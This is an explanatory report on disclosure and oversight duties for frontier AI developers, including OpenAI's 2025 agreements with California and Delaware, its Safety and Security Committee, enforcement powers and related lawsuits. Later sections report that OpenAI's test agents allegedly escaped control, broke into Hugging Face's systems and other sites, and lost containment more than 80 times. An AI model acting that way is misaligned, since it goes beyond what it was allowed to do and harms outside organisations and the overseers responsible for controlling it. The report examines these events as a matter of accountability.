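In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch kept them unpublished to stop developers from training on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, but no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

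In January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contract had barred Epoch from disclosing this until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, and had not named OpenAI. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

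There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI's earlier figure came from a different version of the model, using more computing power and a different set of problems. The difference between the two scores therefore can't show whether early access helped.

Epoch later published who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to tell future contributors at the outset about funding and access. It also withheld the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI to check whether a model did worse on those than on the rest. This check can catch only a large difference, because if a model's true success rate is 25%, chance alone could move its score on 50 problems by about 12 percentage points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.12).

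Form 990 would have been little help to the mathematicians. In 2024 Epoch's income was still reported on the return of its sponsor, Rethink Priorities. If OpenAI's payment was a fee for commissioned work, it belonged in a total for services that doesn't name clients. The return also wasn't due until months after o3's launch, and the mathematicians needed the information before they started writing problems.

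### Ai2's announced funding

Ai2 disclosed its largest partnership at the start, announcing in August 2025 that the National Science Foundation would provide $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to build open models for scientific research. Readers of Ai2's work on that programme can therefore take Nvidia's support into account. Nvidia benefits if scientists get used to models and software that run best on its chips. That interest would matter much more in a comparison of different companies' chips than in a study of how a model learns grammar.

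The public part of the funding is easier to check because the National Science Foundation publishes a description of each award and its standard conditions, whereas Nvidia's terms are in a private agreement. How Ai2 reports Nvidia's share on Form 990 depends on what it receives. It would report computers it keeps as contributed property, but leave borrowed ones out of its contributions. In either case, the public copy needn't name Nvidia, and Ai2 could file the return as late as 15 months after the announcement. Ai2's press release was therefore more useful than its tax return would be. Ai2 chose to name Nvidia, but a charity could usually keep a company's support quiet if it preferred.

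### The invented charity's partners

The table below continues the example of the invented charity, again with made-up details. A real report would name the companies.

| Tie | Public report | Confidential report to the attorney general | What Form 990 would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free computing | A cloud company gave us 83 million chip-hours, worth about $170 million. That is 68% of everything we received. It can end the arrangement with 60 days' notice. | The contract; where the computers are | At most, a total for donated services and facilities |
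| Early access | The cloud company's engineers used the model from 8 February 2027, three weeks before release. They did not see our test questions. | Access records | Nothing |
| Cash gift | A chip maker gave us $1.5 million for salaries. It has no say in our work. | The gift agreement | Part of total contributions |
| Research grant | A drug company gave us $3 million to study the model's use in chemistry. It can delay publication by 60 days but can't block it. | The grant agreement | The amount, without the company's name |
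| Licences | None is exclusive. Anyone can download the model on the same terms. | None | Nothing |
| Shared directors | None | Directors' declarations of interests | Nothing about directors shared with unrelated companies |
| Insiders' investments | The chief scientist owns 12% of a start-up that plans to sell a service built on the model. The stake is worth between $1 million and $5 million. | The start-up's business plan | Nothing |

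The chief scientist's investment is the most troubling entry, because the chief scientist also signed the risk assessment and would gain from the release. The board should have asked someone without a stake to sign the assessment. The 60 days' notice is a concern for later models, because the cloud company could stop the next training run if it disliked how the charity handled this release. It can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

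### Commercial confidentiality

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep prices confidential. A cloud company that gives a charity a large discount doesn't want every other customer to ask for the same, and it might withdraw the offer if the charity had to publish the exact terms. An approximate value is enough for most readers, who need to know that the charity depends on one company for about two-thirds of its resources, but not what that company charges per hour.

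Hiding that a partnership exists is harder to justify. OpenAI may have wanted to keep its plans for o3 from competitors, which could be a fair reason to delay a public announcement by a few months. But Epoch could have told the mathematicians in confidence, if its contract had allowed that. They could then have decided, before doing the work, whether to write problems for an AI developer.

A legal duty to disclose could help charities negotiate. Epoch had to persuade OpenAI to allow disclosure, and by its own account didn't push hard enough. A charity with a legal duty could tell the company that it couldn't keep the arrangement secret. Some companies would then hire a for-profit contractor instead. It's hard to predict how many would, but Google and Nvidia publicly supported Ai2, so publicity is probably part of the appeal for some partners.

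Insiders also have some claim to privacy about their personal wealth. US federal officials already deal with this by reporting investments in ranges, which would be enough to tell a small conflict from a serious one. On their form, Altman's Cerebras stake would fall between $1 million and $5 million, and his Helion stake would be "over $50 million".

Contract terms about control need to be reported more precisely, because a summary can leave out an important exception. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the contract language that defines "safety and security", since the committee's power to approve the Group's decisions depends on that definition. OpenAI could publish it without revealing a price or a technical secret.

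## What did OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two states require it to report, and what followed?

OpenAI promised to give California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the contract that sets the Safety and Security Committee's approval power, so he should already have it. The promise is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a six-page agreement dated 27 October 2025, the day before OpenAI completed its reorganisation. Together with Delaware's Statement of No Objection, the memorandum is the closest real example of disclosure duties written for a charity in frontier AI.

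The attorneys general of both states had to decide whether OpenAI's reorganisation would harm the charity. They agreed not to object in return for promises that mostly concerned who would control the new company, rather than disclosure. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Attorney General Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritised safety and stayed in California.

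Several paragraphs of the memorandum describe what OpenAI Group will do, but only the charity and the attorney general are parties to it. The charity therefore has to use its control of the Group to make sure the Group keeps those promises. A lawyer at OpenAI's operating company signed on the charity's behalf.

### What OpenAI must publish

The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish two things. One, under paragraph 4, is the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter was already online, so paragraph 4 disclosed nothing new, but it gave the attorney general grounds to object if OpenAI took the Charter down.

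The public gets more from paragraph 17, which requires OpenAI Group to provide "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". The paragraph lists no topics, sets no due date and doesn't require anyone to sign the reports. OpenAI can choose how to measure progress toward its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It could count users, scientific discoveries or safety tests, and leave out the year's failures. A report that found OpenAI had moved further from its mission would fit the requirement poorly, since the reports must "demonstrate" progress.

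This duty falls on the Group, not the Foundation. The Group could describe its products and research at length without explaining how the Foundation's directors supervised them. Neither Form 990 nor SB 53 covers that supervision.

The reporting duty should at least last, because the parties can end the memorandum only by written agreement. Some of the memorandum's other promises apply only while the Foundation holds Class N stock, the special shares that let it appoint the Group's directors. The reporting duty in paragraph 17 has no such condition, so the Group would probably still have to publish a yearly report if the Foundation gave up control.

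The memorandum sets no penalty for a late or empty report. If the two sides disagree about what it requires, the Superior Court in San Francisco decides.

Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement every two years. The publicity requirement is weaker than paragraph 17's, but the statement must contain more. It must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. If OpenAI published such a statement every year, the public would learn much more than paragraph 17 guarantees. The Group probably doesn't owe its stockholders its first required statement until October 2027.

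### What only the attorney general receives

Most of the information goes to the attorney general alone:

| Information | Paragraph | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | 4 | The public | At all times |
| Progress toward the mission | 17 | The public | At least once a year |
| Contract giving the Safety and Security Committee its approval power, and material changes to it | 9 | Attorney general | Promptly |
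| Material changes to the committee's authority | 11 | Attorney general | In advance, with no set number of days |
| Operations and progress toward the mission | 18 | Attorney general | Before meetings held every three or six months |
| Major changes to control, mission or headquarters | 19 | Attorney general | 21 days before the Foundation consents |

The memorandum has no confidentiality clause, so OpenAI could publish any of this. The attorney general might be able to release some of it, although other laws protect trade secrets and ongoing investigations.

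Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to send the attorney general written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the Group, a change to the Group's mission, a material reduction in its own rights as holder of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice doesn't count unless it includes all the material facts. Under paragraph 20, the attorney general can hire experts to review the proposed change and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation.

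None of these events concerns the safety of a model, so OpenAI doesn't have to give notice before it releases a dangerous one or report an accident afterwards. Similarly, the attorney general could bill the Foundation for a banker to value a merger, but probably not for an engineer to examine a model, unless the model mattered to one of the listed changes.

Safety is more likely to come up in the regular meetings under paragraph 18. Senior managers from the Group must be available every three months, and directors from the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee every six months. Before each meeting, OpenAI must work with the attorney general's office on an agenda and provide timely information about its operations. This information requirement is broad enough to cover safety tests and incidents, and unlike readers of a published report, the officials can ask follow-up questions. But the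 memorandum doesn't require anyone from the Safety and Security Committee to attend, so officials have no express right under it to question the people who can stop a release.

The quarterly meetings do not seem to have given California everything it wanted, since it also used subpoenas. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over that July's attack on Hugging Face. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The court has not ruled on that claim.

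### Delaware's version

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

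Of the eight commitments Jennings announced in that press release, the only duty to provide information to the state was advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. The press release did not mention the annual public report, which was the only new document OpenAI promised to the public. Not For Private Gain cites paragraph 15 of the Statement of No Objection for that report and paragraph 16 for regular meetings, so the Statement apparently goes further than the press release.

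The two agreements otherwise match closely. The only difference Not For Private Gain found in the notice duties is that OpenAI must tell California, but not Delaware, before moving its headquarters. This makes sense because the headquarters are in San Francisco, so a move would not take jobs from Delaware.

### The Safety and Security Committee's powers

The committee oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. It belongs to the Foundation, so the Group agreed by contract to give it "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions in this area (paragraph 9). Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

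Under paragraph 8, the committee's members and the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. As the committee's chair, Zico Kolter cannot sit on the Group's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors get.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. Paragraph 9 covers "model development", which includes both, but the strongest measure paragraph 11 mentions is halting a release. The contract may settle this. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and there was no release for the committee to halt.

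The memorandum also does not require anyone to report what the committee does. If the committee blocked a model, approved one after a long argument, or never met, OpenAI would not have to tell the public, and the attorney general would have to ask to find out.

### What the committee has done

The best evidence of the committee's work is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

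Kolter's sworn testimony about the delays is good evidence that the committee is more than a formality, since a committee that never delayed anything would be hard to distinguish from one that approved whatever it received. But the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes does not include the models, the dates, the reasons or the length of the delays. A request could have held up a minor model for two days or a flagship for two months. The committee has had its present authority since September 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the restructuring agreements.

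At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave testimony that suggests the opposite. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't regard oversight as the nonprofit's job. That may be reading too much into an answer about research staff, although Taylor could have mentioned the committee and did not do so in the quoted passage.

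The concern about staffing is better supported. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for the committee full time. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the reorganisation, and still had no chief executive in September. A few directors without staff depend on the company's employees to tell them about problems.

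Some employees see the committee as the place to take a complaint. In October 2026, safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to it and two other OpenAI bodies a week after OpenAI dismissed them. Their paper *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* said the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for dismissing them. But if they are right about the fear, the committee has lost some of its best sources of information. The restructuring agreements do not require the committee to answer the letter or tell either attorney general about it.

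In its late November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". This counts in OpenAI's favour, because paragraph 8 is supposed to produce decisions like that. The essay doesn't mention the committee, so readers can't tell whether the committee ordered the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

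### The critics' review

The most thorough assessment of the first year is Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review, written by staff of two advocacy organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They consider the reorganisation "a major loss for the public". But in Not For Private Gain's 2025 *November update*, they called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, mainly because of the safety provisions.

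They rated 20 commitments:

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; the Charter is still online |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; training for directors who sit on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policy and committees of independent directors |
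| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who sits only on the Foundation's board; the annual report |

"Presumed compliant" means that the critics found no sign of a breach, though they usually had no way to look for one. For example, they could not find out how often OpenAI had met the attorneys general or what they discussed. Nor did they know whether the committee's approval contract was still in force, because OpenAI had revealed nothing about it. Including the one uncertain item, outsiders could neither confirm nor rule out compliance with nine of the 20 commitments (45%).

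Most of the commitments the critics could confirm concern things OpenAI displays in public, such as its address, its mission and its Charter. The exception is the committee's power to delay a model, which they could confirm only because Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit. If Musk had settled before then, they would probably have had to presume that commitment too.

The three "potentially noncompliant" ratings are open to argument. Paragraph 8 requires the Group's certificate of incorporation to contain the rule about considering only the mission, and the critics agree that the certificate contains it. They doubt that directors follow the rule, and cite the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. A serious accident is evidence of poor safety work, but managers can make bad decisions without thinking about money. To show a breach, the critics would need to know the directors' reasons,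 which would be in minutes they can't see. They also appear to have finished the review before the September pause.

Paragraph 13 complicates their complaint about resources. It requires the Group to supply staff and technology free of charge if the Foundation reasonably requests them, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement between the two. An understaffed committee could mean that the Group refused to help or that the Foundation never asked. If the Foundation never asked, the Group kept its promise, and the Foundation's directors would have to explain why they made no request. The services agreement and any requests under it are private.

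On the third point, paragraph 15 requires most of the Group's directors to be independent, but lets the Group's board decide who qualifies. The critics point to directors who run companies that are OpenAI's customers. Their concern is reasonable, but the board has probably complied with the paragraph if it judged its members independent, even if it judged them generously.

One of the undecided items changed when the OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who sits only on its board. The appointment fits Delaware's summary, under which at least two of the Foundation's directors must stay off the Group's board.

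California's wording is slightly different. Paragraph 14 requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means current in October 2025, one of the directors who already sat on both boards had to leave the Group's, as OpenAI said at the time that a director would. Adding a new director would not meet that requirement, because the same people would remain on both boards. But "current" could also mean current at the deadline, in which case a newcomer would count. A newcomer who has spent his career on AI safety may also be more useful to the Foundation than an existing director with fewer meetings to attend.

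### The first annual report

The critics expected the first annual report by late October 2026, a year after the reorganisation, but searches have not found it. OpenAI's *Safety* page showed nine posts dated between 7 October and 9 November 2026, including a system card, an updated description of how its models should behave, and a "community safety report" with new protections for teenagers. OpenAI presented none of them as a report on progress toward the mission. It may have published the annual report elsewhere on its website or under another title.

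Even if OpenAI has published nothing, it may not be late. Paragraph 14 gives the Foundation a deadline "within one year of the Recapitalization", but paragraph 17 requires reports only "at least annually". OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026, or that an annual report appears a few months after the year it covers, as a company's accounts do. It could also argue that its safety posts are "reports" and already demonstrate progress. That argument seems weaker, because a collection of posts on separate subjects doesn't show the company's overall progress. The attorneys general could end the uncertainty by publishing the date by which they expect a report.

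Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in the report. Without a report to compare them with, the table shows what the public could already learn about each when the critics wrote:

| Topic the critics asked for | What was already public |
|---|---|
| What counts as a "safety and security" decision | The general wording of the restructuring agreements |
| When the committee used its authority, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon | Two formal requests for delay, without details |
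| The money, staff and technology the committee receives | No figures |
| How the committee learned of safety incidents | OpenAI had said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but not what the committee knew beforehand |
| How directors handle their duties to both boards | The names of those who sit on both, and a promise of yearly training |
| How OpenAI would stop competing and help another project | The promise in the Charter, without a plan |
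| Whether the Foundation would keep its powers after a public sale of shares | Its present powers |
| How the Group decides which directors are independent | The rule that most must be |

Five of the eight topics concern the committee or the overlap between the boards, neither of which paragraph 17 clearly requires OpenAI to cover. The critics chose them because they want to know how the charity uses its control, while a report limited to paragraph 17 could concentrate on what the company achieved. OpenAI could answer most of the questions, such as how many people work for the committee, in a few pages without revealing anything that would help an attacker or a competitor.

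The incidents are the most sensitive topic, since a full account might expose weaknesses that OpenAI hasn't fixed. But the critics asked only how the committee learned of the incidents and what it did, and a list of dates would answer much of that. It would show whether the committee heard in May, when staff first noticed the agents' messages, and so had two months to act before the attack, or heard in July, in which case the failure was in how information reached its members.

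If OpenAI Group goes ahead with its share sale, it must publish a prospectus that describes the rights attached to each class of shares and identifies its independent directors. Investors may therefore get this information before the public gets a mission report. US rules require a company that files confidentially to make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

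## Who could enforce the duties, and with what penalties?

If OpenAI doesn't publish the yearly mission report it promised, a member of the public can complain but probably can't sue. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are responsible for enforcing the restructuring agreements. Most charity law and AI law likewise relies on a public official to notice a failure and decide it is worth pursuing. The fines are usually tiny for an organisation as rich as the OpenAI Foundation.

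### The IRS

The IRS fines a charity for each day that its Form 990 is late or incomplete. For returns due in 2024, a charity with gross receipts above about $1.2 million faced $120 a day, up to $60,000 per return. A smaller charity faced $20 a day, up to $12,000 or 5% of its gross receipts, whichever was less. The IRS adjusts these amounts for inflation and can waive the fine if the charity has a reasonable excuse.

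OpenAI's charity was well below the $1.2 million threshold in 2024, so it would have paid the lower penalty rate if it had filed that year's return late, regardless of the value of the company it controlled.

A charity that files nothing for three years in a row automatically loses its tax exemption. If the OpenAI Foundation lost its exemption, it would have to pay federal tax at 21% on its profits, including gains from selling shares. If almost all of its $140.2 billion in OpenAI Group equity were taxable gain, it would owe about $29 billion in tax on selling the whole stake at that value. But the rule mostly affects charities that have closed or forgotten to file, and a charity with an accountant is unlikely to break it.

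The IRS can also revoke a charity's exemption after examining it, often because insiders or private businesses have benefited too much from the charity. It is very unlikely to do so over an incomplete answer, since taxing the charity would take money away from its charitable purpose. Criminal law gives officers a better reason to be accurate, because someone who knowingly signs a false return can go to prison for up to three years.

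The IRS rarely examines exempt organisations' returns. It examined about 0.7% of them in 2013, according to the Government Accountability Office, and closer to 0.1% in more recent years. Large charities and those that attract complaints are probably examined more often than average. The IRS as a whole also lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who reports to Congress on the agency.

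IRS examiners are mostly specialists in tax and accounting. They could check whether OpenAI paid the 22 grants listed on its 2024 return, but they have no particular ability to judge whether it is building AI safely. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models and could advise the examiners, although tax confidentiality law would limit what they could tell the center. The same law stops the IRS from telling people who complain about a charity what the agency did in response.

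### State attorneys general

Attorneys general can demand a charity's records and ask a court to remove its directors, recover misspent money or dissolve it. In California, a charity that lets its registration lapse cannot legally operate or raise money until it corrects the lapse.

OpenAI's reorganisation shows how much an attorney general can get without going to court. OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion investment in the company, could reduce its contribution if OpenAI hadn't changed its structure by the end of 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). A long investigation could therefore have been very expensive for OpenAI even if it had won. The attorneys general have lost most of that leverage now that the reorganisation is complete, and would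 have to go to court if OpenAI refused to keep a promise.

Most states have few people for this work. The most thorough national survey is still the one Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute published in 2016. It found the equivalent of about 355 full-time staff regulating charities, or roughly one for every 3,000 of the more than a million charities in the United States. Nearly a third of the offices that responded had less than one full-time person.

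California has one of the larger attorney general's offices. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. One expert could tell the state's lawyers which documents to ask for and whether a developer's explanation makes sense. Repeating the developer's tests would take a team, a great deal of computing, and access to the model, which the developer may not want to give.

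### Fines under the AI laws

Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, which allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false or misleading statement that SB 53 forbids, or failing to follow its own framework.

SB 53's section on fines applies only to large developers, so the law sets no fine if the hypothetical charity fails to meet its more limited duties. The attorney general could try to use California's Unfair Competition Law instead, which covers business practices that break almost any other law and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A charity that gives its model away could argue that it has no business practices.

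New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, for breaking the main rules, withholding information or supplying misleading information. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, has more than 100 staff, including technical specialists, though many of them work on other parts of AI policy. The invented charity could be fined up to €15 million in Europe, about a fifth of its yearly income, for a failure that carries no fine under SB 53.

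The table compares the largest fines with the $167 billion in assets that the OpenAI Foundation reported for 2025.

| Law | Largest fine | Who would pay | Share of the Foundation's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax code | About $60,000 for one return | The Foundation | 0.00004% |
| SB 53 | $1 million for each violation | OpenAI Group | 0.0006% |
| RAISE Act | $3 million for each later violation | OpenAI Group | 0.002% |
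| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover | The OpenAI company that provides the models | 0.01% at €15 million |

SB 53's maximum fine is proportionally like a 60-cent fine for a household with $100,000 in savings. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Group would pay the fine and several violations could add up, but the fine is even smaller relative to the Group's value, which investors put at $852 billion in 2026. A public finding that OpenAI had broken a safety law would probably cost the company more than the fine, especially while it prepares to sell shares.

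### Who else can sue

A court will usually hear a case only from someone who has suffered a particular harm. This rule suits ordinary disputes but works poorly for a charity meant to benefit all of humanity, because nobody has a better claim than anyone else. Judges also worry that lawsuits by strangers would use up charities' money.

Before 1964, only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, meaning property given for a specific charitable purpose. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in *Musk v. Altman*, describes the main exceptions since then. In *Holt*, a case about a medical college, the California Supreme Court let trustees sue as well, partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. In 2005, an appeal court let a donor sue over a surgery professorship it had funded at UCLA. Under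 the gift's terms, the money would go to another medical school if UCLA failed to meet the donor's conditions. The *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, now lists the person who created a trust among those who can enforce it.

Giving money to a charity doesn't by itself give a donor the right to sue. A gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create a trust, so someone who sent OpenAI $50 in 2017 with no conditions would probably have no case. California also allows a private person to ask the attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf, but the attorney general can refuse.

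Most critics of OpenAI have therefore had to petition the attorney general. In April 2025, more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labour groups asked Bonta to investigate. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused OpenAI of letting private interests profit from its charitable assets. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening the nonprofit, not selling it. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI later asked Bonta to have the charity's assets independently valued before any public sale of shares, and to check whether OpenAI was keeping to the memorandum. An independent valuation would be useful because the charity's own return is the only public account of its wealth, but Bonta doesn't have to order one and the coalition can't force him to.

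Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), whose staff helped write the Not For Private Gain review, has tried another way into court. On 29 September 2026 it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, accusing the company of breaking a state anti-hacking law and seeking an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. LASST wasn't hacked, but its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that "somebody" had to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

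LASST is suing OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST claims it had to "divert resources" from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

A 2023 California Supreme Court decision gives the claim some support. The court held that an organisation can sue under this law if it spent money responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, as long as the money didn't go towards the lawsuit itself. LASST must show that its work on Hugging Face meets that test, which may be hard for a group whose normal activities include bringing lawsuits. Federal courts are stricter. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an organisation can't create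 standing by choosing to spend money against a policy it opposes.

### What Musk v. Altman decided

Elon Musk had a much better claim to standing than most critics, because he gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. His case depended on whether those gifts had created a charitable trust. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's reorganisation immediately. But Fortune (2025) reported that she strongly indicated she would be inclined to block it if the gifts had created a trust.

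In her January 2026 ruling, the judge decided that Musk could sue, both as the person who created the alleged trust and because he had a special interest in it. OpenAI argued that he had given up any claim by donating through intermediaries, mainly donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction immediately, but the organisation that runs the fund, such as Fidelity or Vanguard, then owns the money, and the donor can only advise it on which charities to support. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument, writing that accepting it would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. She did not decide whether Musk had attached the two conditions he alleged, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it be open source.

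The trial in spring 2026 didn't settle that question either. On 18 May, nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims the same day. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He filed in August 2024, so the trust claim was too late if he knew or should have known of the alleged breach before August 2021.

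The deadline for a donor to sue generally runs from when the donor discovers the problem or should have, so a charity that kept its conduct secret would give the donor more time. Musk called the result "a free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet", which is nearly the opposite of how the rule works. OpenAI won by showing how much it had disclosed. It sent Musk a term sheet for its for-profit subsidiary in 2018, and Microsoft publicly announced its $1 billion investment in 2019. Publishing bad news early can protect a charity from donors' lawsuits, which gives directors a reason to favour disclosure. But a donor who reads the news and waits to see what happens may lose the right to sue.

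Musk said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, but it is unclear whether he has. The appeal described in IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) is by his company xAI, in a separate trade secrets case. Lawyers quoted in Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026) thought an appeal against the verdict would be hard to win, because appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's finding on when someone knew something.

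The ruling on standing is useful to other donors but doesn't bind other courts. It is one federal trial judge's reading of California law, and no appeal court has reviewed it. A donor with clear written conditions would have an easier case than Musk did. The ruling gave no right to sue to members of the public who never gave OpenAI anything.

The public learned a good deal from the case. OpenAI had to hand over internal records, which showed that it moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property and every employee out of the nonprofit after creating its subsidiary in 2019. A year earlier, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". The trial also revealed Altman's business interests and the Safety and Security Committee's two requests for delay.

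Bonta could have sought the same records but did not want to be a party to Musk's case. When Musk named him in it, Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the suit, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). The request is weak evidence of what he thought of Musk's argument, because states are generally immune from such suits in federal court and he was conducting his own review of the reorganisation.

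### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. AFP reported the suit in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

The caption of California's suit against OpenAI cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance. It doesn't cite SB 53, charity law or the restructuring agreements, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes only those two claims. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because a business can violate the Unfair Competition Law by breaking another law in the course of business, but Bonta didn't make it a separate claim. The older laws suit the facts better. SB 53 mostly covers what a developer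 publishes and reports, and its narrow definition of a critical safety incident may not cover the attack. The memorandum has no penalties.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the California Attorney General argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight of its tests. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it tested experimental models, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A developer has to remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do, as the example of the invented charity showed. The state's stronger argument is that OpenAI needed secure test environments and close monitoring after removing safeguards, and allegedly had neither.

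A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a river. California says unsafe testing is a public nuisance because the testing's possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. This is an unusual use of an old law. A judge may ask how one attack on one company harmed the public, which is probably why the complaint also describes attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases.

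According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta publicly called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had found no other incident as severe as Hugging Face. The complaint mentions an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics website in June. Neither side has published a list of the 80, so outsiders can't tell how serious they were.

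The state says it couldn't get that list, among other things. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint, which refers to more than one subpoena, says OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). It had also published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

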